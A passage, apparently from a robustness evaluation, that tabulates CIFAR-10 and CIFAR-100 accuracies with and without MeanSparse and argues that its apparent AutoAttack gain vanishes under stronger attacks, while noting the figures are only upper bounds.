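| CIFAR-10 | With MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | With MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. Under the best known attacks, both networks with MeanSparse are slightly less robust than the originals. APGD lowered their scores once it had usable gradients. This removes the evidence for an improvement, but it doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because all of these figures are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the originals' scores as well.
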